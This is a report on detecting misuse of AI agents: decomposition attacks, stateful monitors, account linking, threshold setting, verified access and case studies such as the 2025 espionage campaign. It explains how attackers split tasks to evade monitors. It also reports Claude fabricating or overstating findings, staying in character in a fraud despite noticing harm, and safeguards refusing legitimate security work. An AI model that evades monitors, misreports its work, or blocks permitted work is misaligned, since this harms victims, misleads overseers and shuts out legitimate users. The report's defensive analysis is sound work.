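One likely reason is that busy clusters collect suspicious-looking entries by chance. Suppose that 1% of honest requests score 0.4 or more, independently of one another. With the limits from the example, five such entries trigger a review. A cluster with 100 honest requests has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least five, and a cluster with 1,000 has a 97% chance. A large provider would therefore have to raise the limit, divide its clusters more finely or discard old entries, and each of these makes it easier to miss a small campaign. Real traffic probably also contains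 far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Detection time is harder to judge. Brown and colleagues measure it by counting the attacker's turns before the first refusal. At 100 to 1, in the slowest 1% of cases, the count was 25.4 harmful turns for the stateful monitor, about a third lower than the standard monitor's 37.2. But they used a missed campaign's full length as its detection time, and the stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns while the standard one missed about 32%. The slowest cases were therefore probably campaigns that the monitors never caught, so these counts are weak evidence of how quickly the stateful monitor detects the campaigns it does catch.

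Only about 1% of requests waited noticeably longer than with the standard monitor. But the delayed requests are mostly ones that resemble suspicious requests, so an honest security tester would probably have far more than 1% of their requests delayed.

The harmless recordings came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, and probably few came from people who legitimately needed the same pieces as the attackers. The test also used security exercises as a stand-in for misuse, though many people do them to learn, and Brown and colleagues stress that they don't think providers should refuse them. On a real service, students and professionals would appear in the same clusters as attackers, so their false-positive rate could be much higher than the average in the table.

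### Two months of adversarial testing

Brown and colleagues had six people spend two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again. A real attacker would have none of this information, so in that respect the test was harder on the monitor than normal use.

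The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though nobody had designed it to. People who try to get past a safeguard rarely succeed at once, and their next attempt usually resembles the last, even when they make it under a new name, so the attempts fall into the same clusters. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged a growing share of harmful requests, both for spread-out attacks and for ordinary jailbreaks. Within a single conversation, the share rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then levelled off, so for long conversations, evidence from other sessions seems to help more than additional text from the same one.

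When testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, the monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It caught all 29 sessions in which they split up a task within a single conversation. Since the monitor changed during the two months, these rates may not match those of the final version. There is also no false-positive rate for honest users, which matters because a stricter monitor flags more honest use as well as more misuse.

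The testing also revealed two faults. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review because neither cluster's sum grew fast enough. The final version therefore matches each request to several related clusters. The second fault affected honest users, because ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept triggering reviews. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries reduced these false alarms. Brown and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved, and found that a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

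### Evidence that accounts belong together

Clustering finds similar requests, but they don't necessarily come from one person. The five requests about the concert hall could come from one ticket tout or from five unconnected developers, and the text might be identical in both cases. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that without reliable evidence of who shares the answers, a provider can't guarantee both strong protection and few wrongful blocks. A provider that wants both therefore needs evidence from outside the conversations, or some way to make new identities hard to obtain.

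Providers already use such evidence against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is often legitimate, but the large providers forbid competitors from doing it with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an ordinary developer could easily reach, and each prompt looked harmless on its own. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow subject.

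Anthropic then used other data to link the accounts. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In the others, Anthropic relied on request metadata and the infrastructure the requests came from. One company had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

Methods for finding fake accounts on social media and review sites combine text and behaviour in a similar way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which treats reviews as points in a network and adds an embedding of each review's text. It can find accounts that post at the same times and write alike. Each sign is common among honest people, but fewer show both.

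Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such signals. These invented figures give the chance that two accounts share a given feature if the same person runs both, and if different people do.

| What the two accounts share | Same person | Unrelated people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 30% | 0.001% | 30,000 |
| Network address | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Hours of activity | 80% | 20% | 4 |

Suppose the odds that two randomly chosen accounts belong to the same person are 1 to 10 million. A shared card and shared hours multiply those odds by 120,000, which only raises the chance to about 1%. Adding a shared network address brings the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Two accounts already in the same suspicious cluster would start from much better odds, and a shared card alone might be enough to link them. It therefore makes sense to cluster accounts by similar requests first, then compare account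 data only within those clusters.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, and often they aren't. A couple who share a card also share a home connection and are awake at the same hours, simply because they live together. The lack of a shared signal is weak evidence that two accounts belong to different people. With these figures, 70% of pairs run by the same person don't share a card, so finding different cards lowers the odds of a common owner only slightly.

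### When the account data mislead

Network addresses are especially unreliable when people reach a model through a reseller. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that merged everything from that network into one history would combine the requests of unrelated people. Some resellers also automatically strip out information about the user, according to a 2026 security advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The provider then has little besides the text of the requests.

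The account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole the key that gave a company's software access to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The payment details and verified identity behind such a key are those of the victim company. A provider could look for a sudden change in network address or type of work, but a new employee can cause both.

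In the same investigation, Anthropic found several groups of activity that used different tools and working methods, but judged from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one criminal operation. An analyst can make this kind of link without a shared card or address, but it depends on the analyst's judgement, so it seems better suited to directing an investigation than to merging accounts automatically.

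Mistaken links matter more when providers act on whole groups. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's campaign against distillation bans entire networks of linked accounts, with thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts banned in a week. If 1% of those links were wrong, the bans would shut out tens or hundreds of honest users every week. A provider can estimate its error rate by running the linking system on customers it knows to be unrelated, such as businesses with separate contracts, and counting how many pairs the system links.

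### Making new identities harder to get

A provider can also make it harder to open many accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested account records on the assumption that each attacker kept one account. They point out that switching accounts is already a burden for attackers, because each new account may need another payment method or another round of verification. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make switching harder. The record of a single account then becomes more useful, because fewer people can escape it by opening another.

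Providers can limit checks to certain users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A provider could likewise ask for identification only before giving access to the capabilities that would do most harm if misused. This spares people with everyday requests, but it still burdens honest researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

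Sun and colleagues also mention rate limits, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials. Rate limits work best against large operations. The biggest of the three distillation campaigns involved more than 13 million exchanges, so with a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day, it would have needed 1,000 accounts for more than four months. The same limit would not affect the tout, who needs only five requests. A reputation system might hinder the tout more, for example by giving new accounts fewer capabilities until they have built up some ordinary history, though honest newcomers would have to wait as well.

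A privacy-preserving credential lets people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. With a suitable design, a person could show that they hold only one account. This would help stop the tout from holding five accounts, without the provider having to keep a database of passports. It wouldn't help if five people each opened one account and pooled the answers.

### Sharing information between providers

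A campaign can also use models from several companies, so that no single provider sees all of its activity. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies behind the distillation campaigns spread their activity over several providers and platforms for this reason. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. They also recommend monitoring for accounts that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open, or whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription.

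Even published reports can help companies link activity across platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how Anthropic's report on an influence operation allowed OpenAI to connect the operation to people it had banned the year before. Neither company's own logs contained all the evidence for this link. Anthropic also shares technical indicators directly with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some of the distillation cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their platforms.

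Indicators of this kind, such as network addresses, help to recognise someone a provider has already identified. They are much less useful for detecting a task that nobody has recognised yet. If the tout gets the page watcher from one company and the form filler from another, neither company has a reason to report anything. To find that campaign, the companies would have to compare requests that look harmless, or at least their embeddings, which would mean sharing data about a great many innocent people.

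Providers can also give shared conclusions more weight than the evidence supports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, attributes the core of one campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Companies may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. But a provider that receives a list of suspect accounts without the reasons can't check it, and if it acts on the list anyway, one company's mistake could lock an honest user out of several services. It would be safer for the provider to treat a shared indicator as one more signal, with its own error rate, and look for supporting evidence in its own traffic.

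## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's flags are wrong, even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a provider's agents have one million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. Suppose also that the monitor matches the stateful monitor at its stricter setting, with 65.8% recall and a 1.47% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
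|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | about 66 | about 14,700 |
| Not flagged | about 34 | about 985,200 |

Only about one flag in 224 is right, which is a precision of 0.45%.

The figure of 100 harmful conversations is invented, and the true number will vary by service and kind of misuse. The error rates come from simulated traffic, where Brown and colleagues measured recall per campaign but false positives per harmless conversation. The example treats each harmful conversation as a separate campaign. If the 100 conversations belonged to ten campaigns, the number of correct flags might be quite different, but there would still be about 14,700 false flags.

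By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 0.658 / 0.0147 ≈ 45. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 223. Perfect recall would raise the ratio only to 68, so a provider that wants better precision has to reduce false positives.

### Reviewing flags in stages

One way to do this is to give flagged conversations a second, more careful review. Suppose this review keeps 90% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones (also invented figures). About 59 correct flags and 147 false ones remain, so precision rises to 29%. The result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

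| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision after the first flag | Precision after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 4% |

The second review can't recover the 34 harmful conversations that the monitor missed, and it misses about seven more. It therefore makes sense to set the first stage loosely and use the second to remove false alarms. At the looser setting that Brown and colleagues tested, with 85.0% recall and 4.30% false positives, the first stage would flag 85 harmful conversations and about 43,000 harmless ones. After the same second review, about 77 harmful and 430 harmless conversations would remain. The provider would catch 17 more harmful conversations, but it would also get about 280 more false alarms and have to put three times as many conversations through the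 second review.

It may be too optimistic to assume that a second review would clear 99% of the false flags. Brown and colleagues' monitor already has a language model review suspicious requests before it refuses any, so the 1.47% are mistakes that remain after one review. A similar model reading the same text would probably repeat many of them. If the second review cleared only 90%, about 1,470 false flags would remain and precision would be 4%. To do better, the second review probably needs new information, such as the account's history or a description of the agent's job.

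### Staffing, delay and automation

If a person takes ten minutes to review a flag and reviews flags for seven hours a day, it would take about 350 people to review every first-stage flag, but only five to review those left after the second review. The second review therefore has to be automated in this example. It also makes the human reviewers' work more bearable, because each of them would see about 12 real cases a day instead of one a week. Someone who clears more than 200 false alarms in a row may well clear the next flag too quickly.

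The provider also has to decide whether the agent waits during a review. An automated check may take seconds, but a person might not get to the case for hours. Waiting that long would make the agent useless for urgent work, so the provider can't hold every flagged conversation until a person has read it.

OpenAI runs an extra automated check on some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology. The user sees a notice that the answer may take longer, and can sometimes retry with a faster but less capable model. If the check finds the answer safe, the user gets it. Otherwise, the system withholds it. If an account makes many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check all of its requests, including those on other subjects. OpenAI says on its help page that a notice alone doesn't mean the user has broken its rules.

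A short delay seems a fair response to weak evidence. But new activity that looks risky extends the period of extra checks, so someone who does security work every day might rarely be free of them.

OpenAI's rules for developers also allow a stronger automated response. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily cut off access to a model while it investigates. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and they may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Cutting off access before the review is reasonable only if most accounts above the threshold are misusing the model or the possible harm is severe. The developer guide doesn't state the thresholds or their precision.

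### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Let p be the probability that the flagged activity is harmful, B the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of the same response to an honest user. The response does more good than harm if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that preventing a batch of fake reviews is worth 100 units and preventing a break-in at a hospital is worth 10,000. With invented costs for three responses, the formula gives these minimum probabilities:

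| Response | Cost to an honest user | Minimum p, fake reviews | Minimum p, hospital break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run another automated check | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Block the request | 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Suspend the account | 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

A first flag has a precision of 0.45%, which justifies another check in both cases but blocking only for the hospital. After the second review, precision rises to 29%, which justifies blocking in both cases. According to the formula, it also justifies suspending the account over a suspected break-in, though this would lock out about five honest users for every two attackers. The formula gives this result because it compares suspension only with doing nothing. If the provider can pause the agent's next action while a person reviews the case, that will usually be better than either.

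The alarm threshold should depend on how easily the harm from missed misuse and from false alarms can be undone. Nobody can recall stolen data, so a monitor should have a lower threshold before an agent copies a database than before it drafts a report. A provider can release a wrongly paused request within minutes, but a wrongly suspended account harms its owner more each day. A provider that corrects its mistakes quickly can therefore set a lower threshold than one that takes weeks.

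A provider deciding whether to lower a threshold should judge the additional flags on their own. In the example, moving from the stricter setting to the looser one catches 19 more harmful conversations and adds about 28,300 false flags, or nearly 1,500 for each extra catch. That might be acceptable if the catch is a hospital break-in and each false flag delays an honest user by a few seconds, but it would be far too many if the catch is a batch of fake reviews and each false flag blocks someone's work. Since one threshold can't suit both cases, the monitor needs a separate score for each kind of harm.

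### Testing the threshold

A provider can compare monitors by measuring each one's recall at the highest false-positive rate the provider can tolerate. If its second review can handle 1,000 flags per million conversations, it needs to know each monitor's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pramod and colleagues used a limit of 10%, so their results are little help in estimating recall at 0.1%.

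Confirming that a monitor has a low false alarm rate takes a large test. If it raises no false alarms in n harmless conversations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 harmless conversations, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. Recall is often even less certain. The 65.8% recall comes from only 50 attacks, so the true figure for similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%. Repeating the test with new harmless traffic but the same attacks does little to narrow that range.

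The harmless conversations used to set the threshold should come from the service's own recent traffic, because a threshold set on synthetic conversations can fail badly on real ones, as it did for the gradient detector.

The false-positive rate for honest work that looks like misuse needs to be measured separately here too. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are legitimate security work and the monitor flags half of those. If it flags 0.98% of everything else, the overall rate is 1.47%, the same as in the example, so the overall rate would not reveal how often the monitor flags legitimate security work.

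A threshold may stop working within months, because people find new uses for agents and the provider releases new models. The share of conversations that a monitor flags can reveal some of this drift, but only in harmless use. If misuse became ten times as common in the example, the share would rise only from 1.48% to 1.53%. A jump to 3% would almost certainly mean that the monitor had begun flagging some kind of honest work, such as entries for a hacking competition.

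Falling recall is much harder to notice. A random sample of 30,000 unflagged conversations would contain, on average, only one missed case. Sampling more heavily from conversations that score just below the threshold would find more missed cases, but not those that score close to zero. The provider can also have its own testers run new attacks every month and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures recall only for attacks the testers think of.

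### Who gets wrongly flagged

Security researchers are especially likely to set off false alarms because they do much of what attackers do, such as looking for weaknesses, writing code that exploits them and taking malicious programs apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made such work harder for people acting in good faith. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

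These refusals can hinder the response to an attack. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models. Claude's safeguards flagged the attack logs as an attack and blocked much of the work, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

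The same report covers the case of a security researcher who posts as log4j. On 23 October 2026, the researcher wrote that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse", along with about $500 of credit. Two days earlier, they had published an analysis of their own Samsung television's software. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reported the researcher's claim that Samsung televisions record sound and screenshots for advertising. The researcher denied ever using OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities to abuse or to write exploits.

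On 3 November, the researcher posted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. The email didn't mention reverse engineering. A week earlier, an OpenAI researcher had written that blocks on reverse engineering were mostly accidental, because the boundary is hard to draw, and that Codex, the company's coding agent, had never banned it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) also reports that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental. If the email is genuine, the closure was a mistake. The account's requests aren't public, so the analysis of the television is only a plausible cause.

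Posts on OpenAI's community forum allege similar mistakes:

- tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, claims to recruit security staff and to have lost an account after pasting in candidates' résumés, which mentioned penetration testing and exploit development.
- In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user writes that OpenAI closed an organisation's account while Codex was producing commands to move the organisation's own servers.
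- The person behind *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, who describes themselves as a doctoral student in AI security, quotes an email in which OpenAI admits having "incorrectly issued a warning", but reports that the account stayed locked.

These stories are one-sided. People whose accounts OpenAI closed for good reason can write such posts too, and complaints can't show what share of closures are wrong. But the stories are useful for designing tests. A monitor should distinguish a résumé that mentions exploits from a request to write one, and a provider can check this without knowing whether the recruiter's story is true. The student's story suggests also testing whether every restriction that resulted from a flag ends when a reviewer clears it, including any that another system imposed.

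### Verified access

A provider can verify in advance which users are defenders, so that its monitor doesn't have to infer this from their behavior. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use their most sensitive abilities.

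The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers:

| Access | Intended work | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anything OpenAI's rules allow | Nothing, all safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to break-ins | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised exploit development and security testing | Fewer refusals from Astra too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

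An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. Organisations apply through a separate process. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI still applies some safeguards to them. Approval covers particular accounts, projects and models, so an approved researcher who uses the wrong project or forgets to switch Daybreak on still gets the standard safeguards.

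OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removes the separate system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse, and its refusals seem to have been the main obstacle for these advanced requests. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with more ordinary defensive work, where the screening system may matter more.

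Verification has a sound statistical basis. If a monitor flags half of all honest security testers' conversations and 65.8% of harmful ones, a flag on a tester multiplies the odds of misuse by only about 1.3. Exploit code in such an account is therefore almost no evidence of misuse. A better test is whether the work stays within the systems that the tester has permission to examine. OpenAI advises its customers to specify those systems, so a monitor could compare the tester's work with what the customer specified.

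OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also argues from fairness. The company doesn't want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it promises clear, objective criteria. In practice, applicants can't easily check how OpenAI applies those criteria. Support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted a technical error in its verification process. It then removed the affected Blue members' access and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

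The programme excludes people under 18 or in some regions, and the paid plan and security key may deter hobbyists. It also requires people to give up some privacy. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, because zero data retention gives the company less insight into how people use them.

An identity check shows who someone is, but that is weak evidence of what they intend to do. A verified employee can still attack a former employer. A thief also gains more from breaking into an approved account than an ordinary one, though the physical keys make this harder. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own errors, so a provider still has to monitor verified users.

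Verification also helps only people who expect to look suspicious. The researcher with the television might have qualified for Daybreak. A recruiter who reads résumés or an administrator who moves servers would have little reason to apply, and might not be eligible. They depend on the provider to set the threshold well and get the second review right.

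## Investigating real misuse campaigns

A reviewer who confirms a flag knows that one conversation was harmful, but not how many other accounts serve the same goal, who controls them or whether anyone has been hurt. If the ticket tout has five accounts, suspending one achieves little. Large providers therefore have threat intelligence teams that treat a confirmed flag as the start of an investigation.

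### From a flag to a finding

The published cases follow roughly the same steps. The team reviews the account's other activity, looks for related accounts, compares its findings with evidence from outside the company and tries to identify who is responsible. It then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve detection.

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for the chikungunya research mentioned earlier. The classifier had blocked every exchange on the subject, so Anthropic could have closed the case. The company looked further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that would normally have handled the request and that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no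 service. Many of these scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

Investigators can find related accounts using the same signals as automated linking, but they have more time to check them. In one influence operation, Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account because the sites shared hosting. But a link between accounts doesn't prove that all of them are misusing the model. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing an armed drone swarm, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.

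Outside evidence helps because each company sees a different part of an operation. An AI provider may see fake news articles while someone is still drafting them, but not what happens to them afterwards. A social media company usually sees only the finished posts. Public records provided the missing evidence about the 70 websites, showing that they had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025.

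Investigations sometimes start with outside evidence. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the report after tips, one from OpenAI about a campaign in Kenya and one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner about a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Attribution, or establishing who is behind the activity, is often incomplete. Anthropic traced the 70 websites to a French advertising agency but couldn't confirm who had paid for the articles. In a case of surveillance of Chinese dissidents, it had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this was a contractor working for government clients. It makes sense to keep such claims separate, because a provider can ban accounts for what they did without knowing who the customer was. A complex attack used to suggest a well-funded team, but Anthropic no longer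 considers sophistication a reliable sign of one, because a single person with an AI agent can now do similar work.

Bans often don't last. The operator of the scientists' platform regained access within days, and within weeks was developing it further through subscriptions under new identities. A ban also can't take back what someone has already obtained. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and because the finished system runs on local AI models, the ban stopped further work on it but didn't shut it down.

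The last step is to turn the case into a detection rule. A man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 accounts, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic expects him to return and has built detection around his behaviour, but has not disclosed what it looks for. A fixed format like this would be easy to recognise, but it would also be easy to change, and a rule based on it could match honest customers. The operator in Kenya used one template both for political posts and for advertising shops, so a rule based on the template alone would flag both. A provider should therefore test each new rule on ordinary traffic before relying on it.

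### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Its investigation, described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), found that a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

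The operators chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks. The program gave these tasks to separate instances of Claude Code, which carried them out mostly with ordinary security tools. Each task looked like legitimate, defensive security work, and the instances lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. The program kept track of the attack, combined results from many sessions and used them to choose the next tasks.

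The table lists the main stages, with a guess at who might have an honest reason to ask for the same work.

| Stage | What Claude did | Who might honestly ask for this |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Listed the target's systems and services | The target's own security staff |
| Finding weaknesses | Tested for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them | A security tester hired by the target |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | A tester with permission to simulate a full attack |
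| Taking data | Copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Hardly anyone |
| Keeping records | Wrote down the systems, passwords and data obtained | Any tester |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. A monitor looking for suspicious instructions from a person would therefore have had very little text to check.

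Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack rather than to any single task, but doesn't specify which measurement led to it. It reports that the campaign sent thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Claude also received far more data than it produced as text, which indicated that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

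Either pattern could have an innocent cause. An insurer that sorts claims automatically might also send several long documents a second and get short answers back, but it has no reason to probe the networks of thirty unrelated organisations. Speed and volume together with such probing are probably much better evidence of misuse than speed or volume alone.

The request rate is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure a day later. An alarm set at the original rate would not go off if the same campaign were repeated.

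Claude's own notes might have been a better place to look. Throughout the campaign, it kept structured files on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of the attack, so that work could resume after an interruption. Most sessions contained only a fragment of the attack, but a session that loaded those files would have contained a record of much of it. Anthropic doesn't report whether its monitors used the files. A provider could look more closely at files that an agent carries from one session to the next, since the user's own system has already combined evidence from separate sessions in them.

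Anthropic's Logan Graham testified about the campaign at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 17 December 2025. In a commentary on the hearing, the security training organisation SANS says the campaign was detected within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which it calls fast for such a complex case. Even if that is fast, two weeks is long enough for more than fifty database extractions in a row, since Claude needed only two to six hours to extract a database.

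Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, and banned accounts as it identified them. An account found only at the end could have stayed active for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack. Banning accounts one by one protects some victims sooner, but it warns the operators, who may switch to accounts the provider hasn't found. Waiting for the full list lets the attacks continue. With intrusions under way, banning accounts immediately seems right.

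The investigators also couldn't assume the transcripts were accurate. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Some passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented public information as secret. An agent's report of a successful break-in is therefore a reason to contact the supposed victim, but it doesn't prove that the break-in happened.

Besides banning the accounts, Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

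### Cases that looked ordinary one conversation at a time

The September 2026 report describes several cases in which reading single conversations would not have been enough to detect the misuse. The clearest is a fraud in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, though about three quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for messages and matches, and the studio hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem authentic.

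From inside a conversation, this looked like an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the false advertising was visible. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

Message volume wouldn't have settled the matter either. The apps sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly two per second, and a popular companion app that is honest about its characters could easily send as many. The evidence was the difference between what the studio told its customers and what it had built. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documents described features that hid parts of them from app-store reviewers. An investigator would therefore learn much more from examining the engineering work and the conversations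 together than from either alone.

A similar contradiction was central to a weapons-related case. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. But the emails to suppliers described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, while briefings for the manager's director explained that the purchases would get around European trade controls. Some of the goods were for Russian government and defence customers, but Anthropic couldn't confirm the final customer for other orders.

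In this case, the paperwork revealed more than the purchasing. Users who are careful about what they ask for may still explain themselves plainly to a manager. So a reviewer with time for only part of an account's history should probably include its reports, plans and summaries, even if no monitor flagged them.

One spyware case provides some evidence that splitting up the work helps a user get past safeguards. An Iranian developer used 16 free, single-person organisations to have Claude build surveillance tools in pieces that looked like normal web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions, but the company gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

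Even when a provider recognises the pattern, it may do so late. A group in northern Yemen split the development of rocket guidance software across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

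### Following a refused request outside the model

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the plan behind it. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

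A standard monitor might have flagged the first request, but the second was an editing job. The second request mattered because the account's history already contained the refused plan, which had nearly the same list of topics. This is another reason to keep refused requests as evidence.

OpenAI also used the status report to look for the campaign on other sites. According to the report, the campaign had launched several hashtags, including an unusual Japanese phrase that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with this hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes that attacked Takaichi on the topics in the plan. Many of the accounts that posted it were new. One older account had been used in January to insult a Chinese dissident who was also named as a target in the user's reports.

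An unusual hashtag is strong evidence because unrelated people are unlikely to invent the same one. Together, the hashtag, timing and topics make a convincing case that the campaign existed. They are weaker evidence of what this user did, since someone who only edited reports for colleagues would leave the same traces.

The user's status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts, and people who write such reports have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI confirmed some details through public posts or earlier journalism, but concluded that it could not prove or disprove every claim. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each.

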